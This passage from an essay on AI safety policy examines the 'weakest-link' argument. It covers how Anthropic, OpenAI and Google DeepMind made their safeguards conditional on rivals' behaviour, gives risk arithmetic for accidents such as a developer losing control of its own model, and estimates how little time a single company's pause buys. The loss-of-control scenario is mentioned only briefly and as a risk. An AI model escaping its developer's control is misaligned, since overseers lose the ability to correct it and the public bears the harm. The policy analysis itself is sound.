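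Defenders may still fall behind for a time. AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If open models make the same jump before hospitals and power companies have fixed their systems, many places could suffer serious attacks at once. That could be a disaster, but each organization that had prepared would reduce the damage, so the claim that partial coverage has no value would still be false.

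### Developers who point to careless rivals

AI companies sometimes use the weakest-link argument in reverse, reasoning that their own restraint won't make the world safer if a rival will build or release a dangerous model anyway. Several have written a version of this reasoning into their policies on when they will strengthen their safeguards or stop.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes open and conditional rules but calls this one a relaxation of commitments that does nothing to reduce harm.

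In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

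OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and it promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to the no-value claim. It says that some of its measures would reduce risk effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

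The soundness of the weakest-link argument depends on the danger, and it is strongest for misuse. If two companies offer equally capable models and only one refuses to help with an attack, the attacker will use the other, since switching websites is much easier than moving to another country. But this holds only once the careless company has caught up. As long as open models lag by several months, the leading companies' safeguards protect abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

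The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, such as a company losing control of its own model. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk is 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.9 percent if one company cuts its own chance to 0.2 percent. If the other four each have a 10 percent chance, the same precautions lower the total from 35.7 percent to 34.5 percent. Careless rivals reduce the benefit of one company's precautions from about 1.7 percentage points to 1.2, so most of the benefit remains. A company that relaxed its precautions because of those rivals would add to a risk that was already very high.

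A pause by one company delays the technology only until a rival reaches the same point. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February 2026, score 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 156.6. If Anthropic alone had stopped before releasing its model, OpenAI's model would still have reached that level the same day. If all three companies had stopped, Meta's Muse Spark would have come within a fraction of a point two months later, assuming Meta hadn't relied on their work.

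Together with Scher and colleagues' estimates, this suggests that a pause might gain almost no time if one company stops, roughly two months if three companies do, roughly six months if the whole United States does, and a couple of years if China joins. Anthropic therefore has a good argument that pausing alone would hardly delay anyone else. But that argument doesn't justify weaker precautions against accidents, and it is also a reason to seek a joint pause with the few companies and governments whose participation would add the most time.

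The clauses about rivals could also make the weakest-link rule true when it otherwise wouldn't be. If every company may drop to the level of the least careful one, a single careless company can lower the protection of all the others, even against accidents that have nothing to do with that company. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because a standard slightly above a very low one is still low.

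Conditional promises can also encourage companies to pause. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. They could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. A company could use such a registry to promise to pause if named rivals did. It would lose little if they refused, and its promise would give each of them a reason to agree.
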